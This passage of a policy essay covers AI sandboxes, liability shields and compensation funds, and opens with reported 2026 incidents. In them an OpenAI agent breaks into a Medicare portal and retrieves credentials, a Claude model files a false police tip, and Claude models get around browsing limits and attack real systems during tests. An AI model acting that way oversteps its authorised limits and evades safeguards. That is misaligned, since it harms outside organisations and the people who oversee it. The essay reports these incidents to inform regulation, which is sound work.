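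Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, was also slow to respond. Its staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The account was still unreliable after the wait, because the email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI later said the model had retrieved some.

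OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It tightened network restrictions, expanded monitoring and promised to report incidents immediately. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the company as constructive and open once the breach was public.

In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) noted that it remained unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian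 law.

### Claude on police and government websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described several actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. In the best-known case, on 18 July, an automated test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, it sent the police a tip about seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

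Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the test's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. They called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

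In other cases, Claude ran commands on an outside server, accessed data that the owner had restricted or charged for, and got around limits on its own browsing tool. These cases came from evaluations and Anthropic's internal use of Claude, and some involved US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It notified each agency, briefed the White House, and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

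Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but people who depend on those systems must rely on the organisations to tell them what happened.

### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents in which some of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

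In the tests, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

OpenAI's agent went beyond its task in the Medicare case, whereas Anthropic's models were apparently doing roughly what the testers wanted, but against real targets. The distinction matters for deciding what the developer did wrong, but it would matter little to the company whose website was attacked.

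### Whether a sandbox would have waived the fines

Suppose that a regulator had been supervising the Medicare test under each of the three schemes.

| Scheme | Would it have waived a fine for the breach? | Would it have required a report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for breaches of the Act, if the company kept to its plan and followed guidance in good faith | Probably only if the plan required one |
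| Utah | Only for breaking the rules listed in the agreement | Depends on the agreement; ElizaChat's covered harm to users |
| SANDBOX Act | Only for breaking the waived federal regulations, while the company kept to its agreement | Probably not, because the agency was not a consumer |

None of these schemes would excuse hacking. The AI Act's waiver covers administrative fines, not criminal penalties. A Utah agreement leaves in force every law it does not list, and the SANDBOX Act does not allow waivers of statutes. A prosecutor could therefore still bring charges, but would usually have to prove that someone intended the access, which OpenAI could deny.

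The AI Act might not allow a fine here, because it largely exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. If the Act did apply, the parties would argue about whether OpenAI had kept to its sandbox plan. The waiver of fines in Article 57(12) depends on what the company did, so OpenAI could say that it had set a permitted task with the agreed safeguards. The regulator could answer that a plan to collect public statistics does not cover breaking into a server.

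Whether the company complied would probably depend on the wording of the plan. The company might have kept a promise to instruct its agent to use only public data, but it would have broken a promise that the agent would use only public data. A regulator should insist on the second wording, because the agent's actions affect outsiders whatever its instructions were. Anthropic's July tests would violate any plan that required a sealed environment, even though an outside partner built them.

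The gaps in the reporting column are more troubling. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights law. Copying technical files and public health statistics probably does not qualify, and neither does sending a false tip that nobody read. The SANDBOX Act's 72-hour reporting requirement would not cover any of these events, and its deadline would have passed weeks before OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach.

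### What the outsiders could have claimed

Article 57(12) would have preserved Services Australia's claim for damages, but the claim would have been weak. The agency's loss was mostly the cost of investigating and repairing its system. As an organisation, it could not have claimed under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, and negligence law in many countries does not readily compensate for purely financial loss.

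In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims recover investigation and repair costs if those costs total at least $5,000 within a year. But the victim must generally show that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without permission, so intent would again be an issue. The developer might also argue that the agency was careless in leaving the flaw there.

OpenAI found no evidence in its review that patients had lost anything. If the agent had copied their records, the directive would not cover the loss of privacy alone, but patients might be able to claim compensation under EU data protection law, even for distress.

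The Philadelphia police lost a little time checking their records. With a less effective spam filter, a detective might have spent days on the tip, or a family might have heard that there was a new witness. The family could suffer real harm and have no claim, because the directive compensates for psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and American courts are wary of claims for distress caused by carelessness without physical injury.

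The fine waiver matters more than it first appears to. Lawsuits are usually a greater threat to a large developer than fines, but an intrusion like these may leave nobody with a claim worth bringing. If the regulator also waives the fine, the developer may face little except bad publicity.

The Medicare case drew considerable publicity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person before a parliamentary inquiry. But a breach can be publicised only if an outsider learns of it.

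### Consent on the open web

The AI Act's consent rules for real-world tests protect the people who take part. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police did not take part and had no chance to refuse. When a test uses randomly selected web pages, it could affect almost any website owner, and a developer cannot ask them all for consent.

A developer could reasonably argue that its agent doesn't need permission to read public web pages, since people read them without asking and search engines copy millions a day. This argument is much weaker for submitting a form, because someone may have to act on its contents. A sandbox plan could let an agent read public pages freely but forbid it to submit anything unless the site's owner had agreed.

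Besides instructions, the plan would need technical limits that hold when an instruction has a gap or the agent ignores it. Anthropic's list of banned actions did not cover forms, and OpenAI's agent did things the company had not authorised.

Cutting off the live internet, as Anthropic did, protects outsiders better. But developers must eventually test a product on real websites if people will use it there, because tests on copies alone will miss problems. A sensible order would be copies first, then sites whose owners have agreed, and the open web last.

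The AI Act also requires the results of some real-world tests to be reversible. The police could delete a false tip and Services Australia could replace stolen credentials, but neither could have made copied patient records secret again.

### Good faith after a test leaves its bounds

Good faith usually means honesty. By that definition, a developer that doesn't know its agent has broken into a server can still be acting in good faith, even if better monitoring would have revealed the break-in.

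There is a serious case for leniency towards a developer that discovers an incident late, because fear of fines could discourage developers from searching their logs, and a regulator without access to those logs depends on such searches. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach through a search covering billions of runs, and Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day.

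Both companies also had less warning than a developer would have today, because the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* dates that disclosure to 21 July.

The developer chose to connect the agent to the internet, and only the developer could watch what the agent did. If developers always kept their relief from fines or liability when they discovered a breach late, those with the weakest monitoring would keep it longest. Relief should therefore depend on whether the developer was monitoring the test as closely as a competent developer would. Hindsight could bias that judgment, since nearly every missed breach looks obvious afterwards. Writing the monitoring requirements into the plan would reduce that problem.

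The case for leniency is much weaker once the company knows about the breach. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw on 15 September, more than a month after OpenAI had documented the breach. In that time, an attacker could have found the same flaw, and the agency did not know it needed fixing. A short warning in August, marked as preliminary, would have let the agency start work on a fix.

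A sandbox could speed up warnings, because a company in one already has a contact at the regulator, who should be able to reach the right people faster than a public inbox that staff check once a day. But the regulator would have to pass the warning on. A better rule would require the company to stop the test and warn both the regulator and the affected outsider within a few days of discovery, or lose its protection from that point. Under that rule, OpenAI might have kept its protection for the June breach but not for its silence after 12 August.

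Prompt notice and a regulator's power to halt a trial both do little about harm already done. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for almost eight weeks but did Australia little harm, because the agent was looking for spending figures on skin medicines. The same gap in monitoring could be disastrous if an agent were disrupting a hospital or helping someone make a weapon.

Australia may adopt a tougher standard. The review that followed the breach suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. An honest developer could therefore commit the offence without knowing what its agent had done. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government has accepted the review's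 recommendations, including one to consider such reforms.

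## Liability shields in return for safety commitments: the Illinois bill and private certification

Australia may punish AI companies for harm they failed to prevent. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which a state senator proposed in February 2026, would instead protect the developer of a powerful AI model from liability for a catastrophe if the developer had published certain safety documents and had not caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. A year earlier, the policy analyst Dean Ball had proposed a more careful scheme, in which private bodies would certify developers and certification would protect them from lawsuits over what customers did with their models.

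Neither proposal is a sandbox. No regulator would supervise a trial, and the protection would cover products on general sale to any number of customers. They are relevant here because they offer developers relief from liability for catastrophic harm, whereas the sandboxes in Europe and Utah leave victims' claims in place.

### What SB 3444 covers

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer of a frontier model "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets the bill's conditions. The bill defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

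A critical harm must first be large enough: the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

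If an AI model helped someone make a weapon, the bill would protect the developer only if the weapon hurt 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. If the weapon were a nerve agent that killed 12 people, their families could still sue, because 12 deaths are too few to count as a critical harm. Some press accounts, such as *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), wrongly listed weapons as a separate trigger, as though any harm from an AI-assisted weapon would qualify.

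The second route is broader than the similar lists in the state laws on frontier models because it includes crimes that require only negligence. Those laws do not cover an AI prescriber's repeated dosing mistake, but it could count as a critical harm under SB 3444 if a doctor who made the same mistake would have committed a crime. Unlike California's definition, the bill also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer could try to add up the injuries from several incidents to reach 100.

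California's AB 316 (California Legislature, 2025) bars a company that is sued from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, though the company can still dispute causation or foreseeability. Under the Illinois bill, by contrast, the AI's autonomy would have helped the company escape liability.

### What a developer had to do in return

A developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it until releasing the model. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as how the developer tests for critical harms, what it does when a test shows danger, whether it uses outside assessors and how it secures the model. On release, the developer also had to publish a report naming the model and summarising the test results. It could redact trade secrets and proprietary information from both documents.

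The bill set no minimum standard for the tests and gave no agency the job of judging them. A developer could satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it used none. It also had to describe how it would monitor a deployed model, but the bill did not make the protection depend on carrying out that monitoring. Neither document was necessary for a new model that seemed no more dangerous than one the developer had already evaluated in a similar way.

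A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify in one of two other ways. It could agree to follow the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI already had. Signing the code doesn't reduce a developer's liability in Europe, but it would have helped remove liability in Illinois. Or the developer could sign an agreement that let a US federal agency test its models and publish information about models already on the market. The models didn't have to pass the tests for the developer to qualify.

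A developer using the federal route had to certify its agreement to the Illinois attorney general. A false certification would violate the act, but the bill set no penalty for violations.

### The hundredth injury

Suppose a developer skips a routine safety test before releasing an AI agent. A water company uses the agent to run a treatment plant. With no human involved, the agent changes the chemical dosing and poisons the supply, which would be a crime if an engineer did it. The developer was careless but not reckless, because it had no idea the agent might do this.

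If the water seriously injures 99 people, all of them can sue the developer. At $2 million each, the developer could owe $198 million. If the water seriously injures one more person, the harm becomes critical and the developer owes the hundred victims nothing. They could still sue the water company, which the bill does not protect, but they would have to show that it was also at fault.

In court, the developer would try to prove that at least 100 people were seriously hurt, while the victims' lawyers would try to show that a few of the injuries were minor, which reverses their usual positions. The bill does not define "serious injury", so the two sides could dispute which injuries count. On a literal reading, someone with kidney failure from the poisoning could not sue, but someone with a day of stomach cramps still could, because a minor injury is not a critical harm.

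The shield would cover accidents that injure 100 or more people, which could skew safety decisions made before release. A company with a limited safety budget would have more financial reason to prevent an accident that might injure 50 people than one that might injure 5,000.

It is reasonable to treat very large claims differently, because insurers may refuse to cover them and a company that owes more than it owns cannot pay in full. A cap would deal with that problem while still making the developer pay up to the limit. SB 3444 would instead have cut liability from just under $1 billion to zero once property damage reached the bill's threshold. A leading laboratory could also pay far more than $1 billion. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $900 billion, which makes the threshold about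 0.1% of the company's valuation.

### OpenAI's support and retreat

OpenAI backed the bill in the spring. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported the company's view that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. OpenAI also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. Its head of global affairs had made a related request in an August 2025 letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), which asked the state to treat companies that followed international or federal frameworks as complying with its own rules. That idea does not require a liability shield, and a company facing overlapping safety rules has a fair case for it.

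Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That slightly overstates the protection, since the bill left developers liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. Anat Lior, another law professor, said that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard.

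Proving recklessness would be easier than proving intent. If a developer's own tests had shown that a model could help make a weapon, and the developer released it without safeguards, a jury might well find the developer reckless. But recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so a developer that had run fewer tests would be harder to sue. The bill required a summary of testing but let the developer choose the tests, which gave it some reason to avoid the ones most likely to produce alarming results.

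By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* first reported the change, quoting written testimony to the Illinois Senate by the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had supported the bill because it helped align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the shield as an endorsement.

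This account of the bill is hard to accept. SB 3444 made publishing a protocol and a report conditions for obtaining the shield, not general requirements. Without the shield, a developer's only duty would have been to tell the truth in a certification, and it would have had no reason to file one. Transformer reported that the bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, the company disavowed the shield in writing and endorsed a much stronger bill, which counts for more than its explanation for supporting the first one.

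SB 3444 has not left committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee's deadline three times and, on 22 May, returned the bill to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

### The law Illinois passed instead

The legislature chose SB 315, which succeeded SB 3261 and contains no liability shield. It passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

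The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk and to protect whistleblowers. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. From 2028 they must also pay an independent auditor to check every year that they follow their own frameworks, a requirement no other state has. SB 3444 would have let a developer check its own compliance and also shielded it from liability.

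The two bills also treated scale in opposite ways. The draft findings in SB 3261 stated that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". SB 3444 would have removed a developer's liability for carelessness once the harm was large enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, but some of the industry did not, including the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

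### Ball's case against lawsuits over misuse

Ball's (2025) argument for relief in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* is much better than SB 3444's. He accepts that tort law, the law of wrongful injury, should handle many of the harms AI causes in everyday use, but he objects to making developers pay when a customer misuses a model and hurts someone else.

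Ball's main argument is that AI will become a platform on which almost everything depends, like electricity or the telephone network. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball argues that legislators have protected such companies because the possible misuses are so varied that statutes and regulation handle them better than lawsuits do.

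He adds that negligence law depends on whether the defendant could reasonably foresee the harm, and that almost any harm is foreseeable from a machine with general intelligence. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence and starts to sell it. If the seller had to pay for everything that buyers later did with their intelligence, nobody would sell the water.

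The remaining objections are more practical:

- Most injury cases settle or fail before trial, so courts produce few precedents. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries.
- Only about half of the money awarded reaches victims. The rest goes on lawyers and administration.
- Claimants sue whoever has the most money. The Chinese AI agent Manus ran partly on an Anthropic model, so someone injured by Manus might sue Anthropic even if the fault lay with the company that built the agent.
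- A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot monitor users. A claimant could always argue that it should have kept the weights private, so negligence law might in practice make it pay however careful it was.
- One unexpected ruling by a judge and jury with no expertise in AI could set the American industry back by months while it competes with China.

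The platform comparison is weaker than it looks, because an electricity company cannot distinguish the power a murderer uses from anyone else's, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon and can watch for customers who keep asking. Ball himself lists resistance to manipulation and monitoring for illicit requests among the jobs for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. If the developer is best placed to prevent some misuse, there is good reason to hold it liable when it carelessly fails to do so.

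The seller of the water would also have less to fear than Ball suggests. Under fault liability, a careful seller is not liable for a harm just because it was foreseeable, and courts are often reluctant to blame a company for a stranger's crime. A developer that took sensible precautions should usually win. That may not reassure a company when no court has yet decided what sensible precautions are, and Ball is right that the first decisions could be erratic.

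His practical complaints apply best to ordinary injuries. It is wasteful for lawyers to take half the money in ten thousand modest claims, and unfair to sue Anthropic for another company's mistake just because Anthropic is rich. After a catastrophe, however, the person who misused the model will rarely have enough money to compensate the victims, and the developer may be the only party at fault who can.

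### Certification in place of lawsuits

Under Ball's scheme, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. If someone else misused a certified developer's model and injured a person, the developer could not be sued in tort unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. SB 3444 would have excused gross negligence, which is much more serious than an ordinary mistake.

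Competition between certifiers could encourage better methods, but it could also lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier. To deter this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. A developer would therefore have reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. This might work if the commission were willing to revoke licences. But if three of the largest AI companies shared a certifier, the commission might hesitate, because revocation would expose all three to liability, including any that had done nothing wrong. Revocation would help people already injured only if it applied retroactively, which the proposal does not specify.

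Under Ball's proposal, certified developers would still be liable under civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes, and for ordinary accidents on their premises. They would also remain liable for harm from their own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes its secure test environment and starts defrauding people on the internet.

That exception would have covered the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems, because the companies were running the models themselves. Under Ball's scheme, Services Australia would have kept whatever claim it had against OpenAI. SB 3444 would also have preserved that claim, because the harm was so small. But if an escaped model had killed 100 people, SB 3444 could have protected a careless developer, while Ball's scheme would have let the families sue.

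The hardest case for Ball's scheme is a catastrophe caused by a customer. If a terrorist used a certified model to make a weapon that killed thousands, the main version of the scheme would bar claims against the developer unless the developer had been at least grossly negligent. The victims would never have agreed to this arrangement, and the scheme has no fund to compensate them.

Ball suggests a variation that would address much of this. The protection could apply only to harm below a set threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or some number of deaths. Above that, the law could remove the protection entirely or replace it with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Ball notes that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

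This threshold is the reverse of the one in SB 3444. It would shield developers from the many smaller claims that Ball thinks courts handle badly, but leave them exposed to liability when the harm is very large. A sharp cut-off would still produce odd results, since victims of $499 million in damage would get nothing from the developer, while victims of $501 million could claim the full amount. But a developer would have more reason to prevent the worst accidents.

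### California tries the idea

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a version of private certification in the California Senate in 2025 as SB 813. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff.

The original bill went much further than Ball. If a private body had certified an AI model or application, anyone sued for personal injury or property damage could use the certificate as a complete defence, except against a claim of intentional misconduct. The protection covered businesses that used the product as well as its developer, and it applied even when the harm did not result from misuse by customers.

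The committee illustrated the problem with the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars then killed a pedestrian, her family could not sue the company or the developer, even though the company knew of the danger. The committee added that businesses would have a reason not to investigate a certified product, since evidence of what they knew might help a claimant prove intent.

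Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, replied that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies and that independent specialists could keep standards up to date. This is a good argument for having certifiers, but it doesn't explain why a certificate should block a lawsuit. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it followed a respected standard. That evidence should help the company if the standard is good, so it needs immunity mainly when the standard is too weak to persuade a court.

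Much of the industry also opposed the bill, even though it offered immunity. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet thought its terms were too vague and wanted more industry involvement in the certifying bodies.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. This conceded more than it may seem, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would mostly have given the developer a helpful fact to put before a jury. The bill stalled in committee on 23 May 2025, according to BillTrack50. McNerney revived it, and a new version passed the Senate 31–7 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*.

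The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026, along with a bill that creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. The final version no longer included the liability shield. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law, which requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Developers may choose to hire one at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. If someone later sues a developer, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is much how American courts treat industry custom.

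| | Who checks the developer | When a developer still pays | Very large harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Nobody | If it was intentional or reckless | Protected only if the harm is very large |
| Ball's main proposal | A licensed private body, every year | If it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or was using the model itself | Protected if a customer's misuse caused it |
| SB 813 as introduced | A private body | If its misconduct was intentional | Protected |
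| SB 813 as signed | An auditor, if the developer hires one | Whenever existing law requires it | No protection |
| SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Whenever existing law requires it | No protection |

### Whether relief buys safety information

Supporters of a shield can argue that the public could get more openness from developers in return. Without a shield, lawyers may warn a developer that an alarming test result will become evidence against it, so the developer may test less, write less down or keep the result to itself. Ball similarly argues that companies share sensitive information with a regulator only if they trust it not to use that information against them.

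A liability shield could also get developers to keep their safety commitments. Under SB 315, a developer that breaks its own safety framework risks a fine of at most $3 million per violation. If breaking the framework also meant losing its protection from a $10 billion lawsuit, the developer would have a much stronger reason to comply. This is probably the best argument for conditional relief, but it only helps if the commitments are demanding. SB 3444 let developers write their own, and a company that could lose billions by breaking a commitment would write one that is easy to keep. Under Ball's proposal, the standard would at least come from certifiers instead of the developers.

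The recent state laws suggest that legislators can get disclosure without offering relief in return. California, New York and Illinois all required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents without shielding them from liability. Illinois also required outside audits, and two of the companies that would have to pay for them supported the requirement. Anthropic said the Illinois law was based on practices that leading laboratories already followed voluntarily. A shield would therefore have rewarded those laboratories for disclosures they were already making.

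SB 3444 might not have led developers to produce any new documents. Another clause would have treated a developer that complied with a similar law in another state as complying with the Illinois act, so any company that followed California's law could have argued that it already qualified for the liability shield.

OpenAI's later conduct also suggests that it did not need a liability shield to accept disclosure rules. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI publicly backed California's law as part of an effort to raise safety standards across the industry. One expert told the magazine that this might also help OpenAI protect its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors, and might reassure regulators after its models hacked Hugging Face. A large company can therefore have reasons to support disclosure rules that are unrelated to immunity.

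This evidence is limited because the state laws mostly require summaries, which a company can write without revealing much. A shield might persuade developers to hand over more valuable material, such as records of near misses or the full results of dangerous-capability tests. Nobody has tried this, and SB 3444 did not require developers to provide such material.

Disclosure rules also lead to disputes about compliance. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the California law when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). Such a dispute can end in a fine in California, but a similar one under SB 3444 could have decided whether hundreds of bereaved families had any claim against the developer. The main evidence might have been a partly redacted protocol.

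An optional shield also appeals most to the developers with the most dangerous models. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a company $100 billion in damages. Protection is worth about $10 million a year to a company that thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and $1 billion a year to one that thinks it is 1 in 100. A strict certifier could turn the second company away, but SB 3444 had no certifier. A start-up with few assets has little to lose in a lawsuit, so it would give up little information in return for protection.

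Developers may be willing to pay for audits without any immunity because certification would improve their reputation. Ball expects that a quasi-official certificate would help them sell to businesses, especially in regulated industries, and thinks this could matter more to them than an ordinary fine. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also suggested that the trust a certificate creates might be incentive enough. California's final law will test this once the state starts to designate auditors. If few developers volunteer, supporters of a shield will have better evidence that one is needed.

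Legislators who want more candour could also protect the information developers report without limiting victims' right to sue. Since 2005, US federal law has kept many of the safety reports that hospitals send to specialist organisations out of court, but an injured patient can still sue for malpractice and use medical records as evidence. A similar rule could let an AI developer report a near miss without giving future plaintiffs a document to use against it.

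Another option is a safe harbour from antitrust law. Ball notes that AI companies may break antitrust rules if they share safety information directly with each other. Transformer reported that in May 2026 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked federal competition authorities for a safe harbour that would let OpenAI and Anthropic work together on safety evaluations. The companies could then warn each other about a dangerous flaw without fear of an antitrust case, and anyone injured by the flaw could still sue.

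## Paying victims from public or pooled funds: vaccines, nuclear power and a proposal for AI sandboxes

Illinois's SB 3444 would have relieved AI developers of liability without giving their victims any other source of compensation. Two older American schemes, one for vaccines and one for nuclear power, limit what companies owe but still pay the people those companies injure. In *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), Ha-Chi Tran, a researcher at the London School of Economics, proposes an AI sandbox fund modeled on the vaccine scheme. Other writers want to adapt the nuclear scheme to the companies that build the most powerful AI models.

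### The vaccine injury programme

In the early 1980s, a surge of lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus drove manufacturers out of the market. Tran notes that by 1984 only one American company still made the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which has accepted claims since 1988. The program offers no-fault compensation: a fund pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless.

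The money comes from a tax on vaccines. The Health Resources and Services Administration's *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* gives the rate as 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. The policy-tracking site PolicyRisk puts the fund's balance at about $4.6 billion.

An injured person claims against the government, not the manufacturer, and a federal court decides. She must link the vaccine to her injury, but she doesn't have to show that it was defective. She can often rely on an official table of injuries. If she suffers a listed injury within the listed time after the dose, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause, as the American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* explains. For any other injury, she must prove causation.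 According to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, the table covers 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, and the programme has awarded about $5 billion on about 12,300 claims. The average is roughly $400,000 per claim.

The U.S. Code sets out what the fund pays:

- $250,000 for a death;
- up to $250,000 for pain, suffering and emotional distress;
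- reasonable medical and care costs that no insurer or other public programme covers, with no cap;
- lost earnings, with no cap;
- reasonable lawyers' fees, sometimes even when the claim fails.

The vaccine compensation program pays no punitive damages. Congress set the two $250,000 figures in 1986 and has never raised them, so inflation has cut their value by well over half.

The programme also restricts lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code's *Petitions for compensation*, nobody can sue a manufacturer or the person who gave the vaccine for more than $1,000 without first filing a claim with the programme. The claimant then chooses between the award and a lawsuit. Most who sue have a weak case, because the law protects manufacturers from claims over the unavoidable side effects of a properly made and labelled vaccine. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that this protection rules out all claims that a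 vaccine was defectively designed.

One clause of the vaccine program would be worth copying in an AI fund because it made a company's protection depend on the victim being paid. For injuries from vaccines given before October 1988, Congress paid compensation from annual budgets instead of the tax, and if the budget could not cover a payment due to a claimant, she regained her right to sue.

### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

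Vaccine makers faced many separate claims. Nuclear companies in the 1950s feared a single accident that could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 spreads the cost of such an accident across the industry and caps it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current figures:

1. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a year.
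2. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that the claims may exceed both layers, each owner can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

Together these come to just over $16 billion, the most that the industry can owe for one accident. Above that cap, Congress has promised only to decide whether victims need more help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, describes the government as the scheme's top layer, but the Act does not guarantee victims any particular sum from the government. Europe's Paris Convention on nuclear liability makes a firmer public commitment. It requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member countries jointly, according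 to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026). The total is about a tenth of the American pool.

Reactor owners pay most of the American compensation money only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls these second-layer payments "retrospective premiums". The arrangement costs little in ordinary years, but it relies on every owner being able to pay after an accident.

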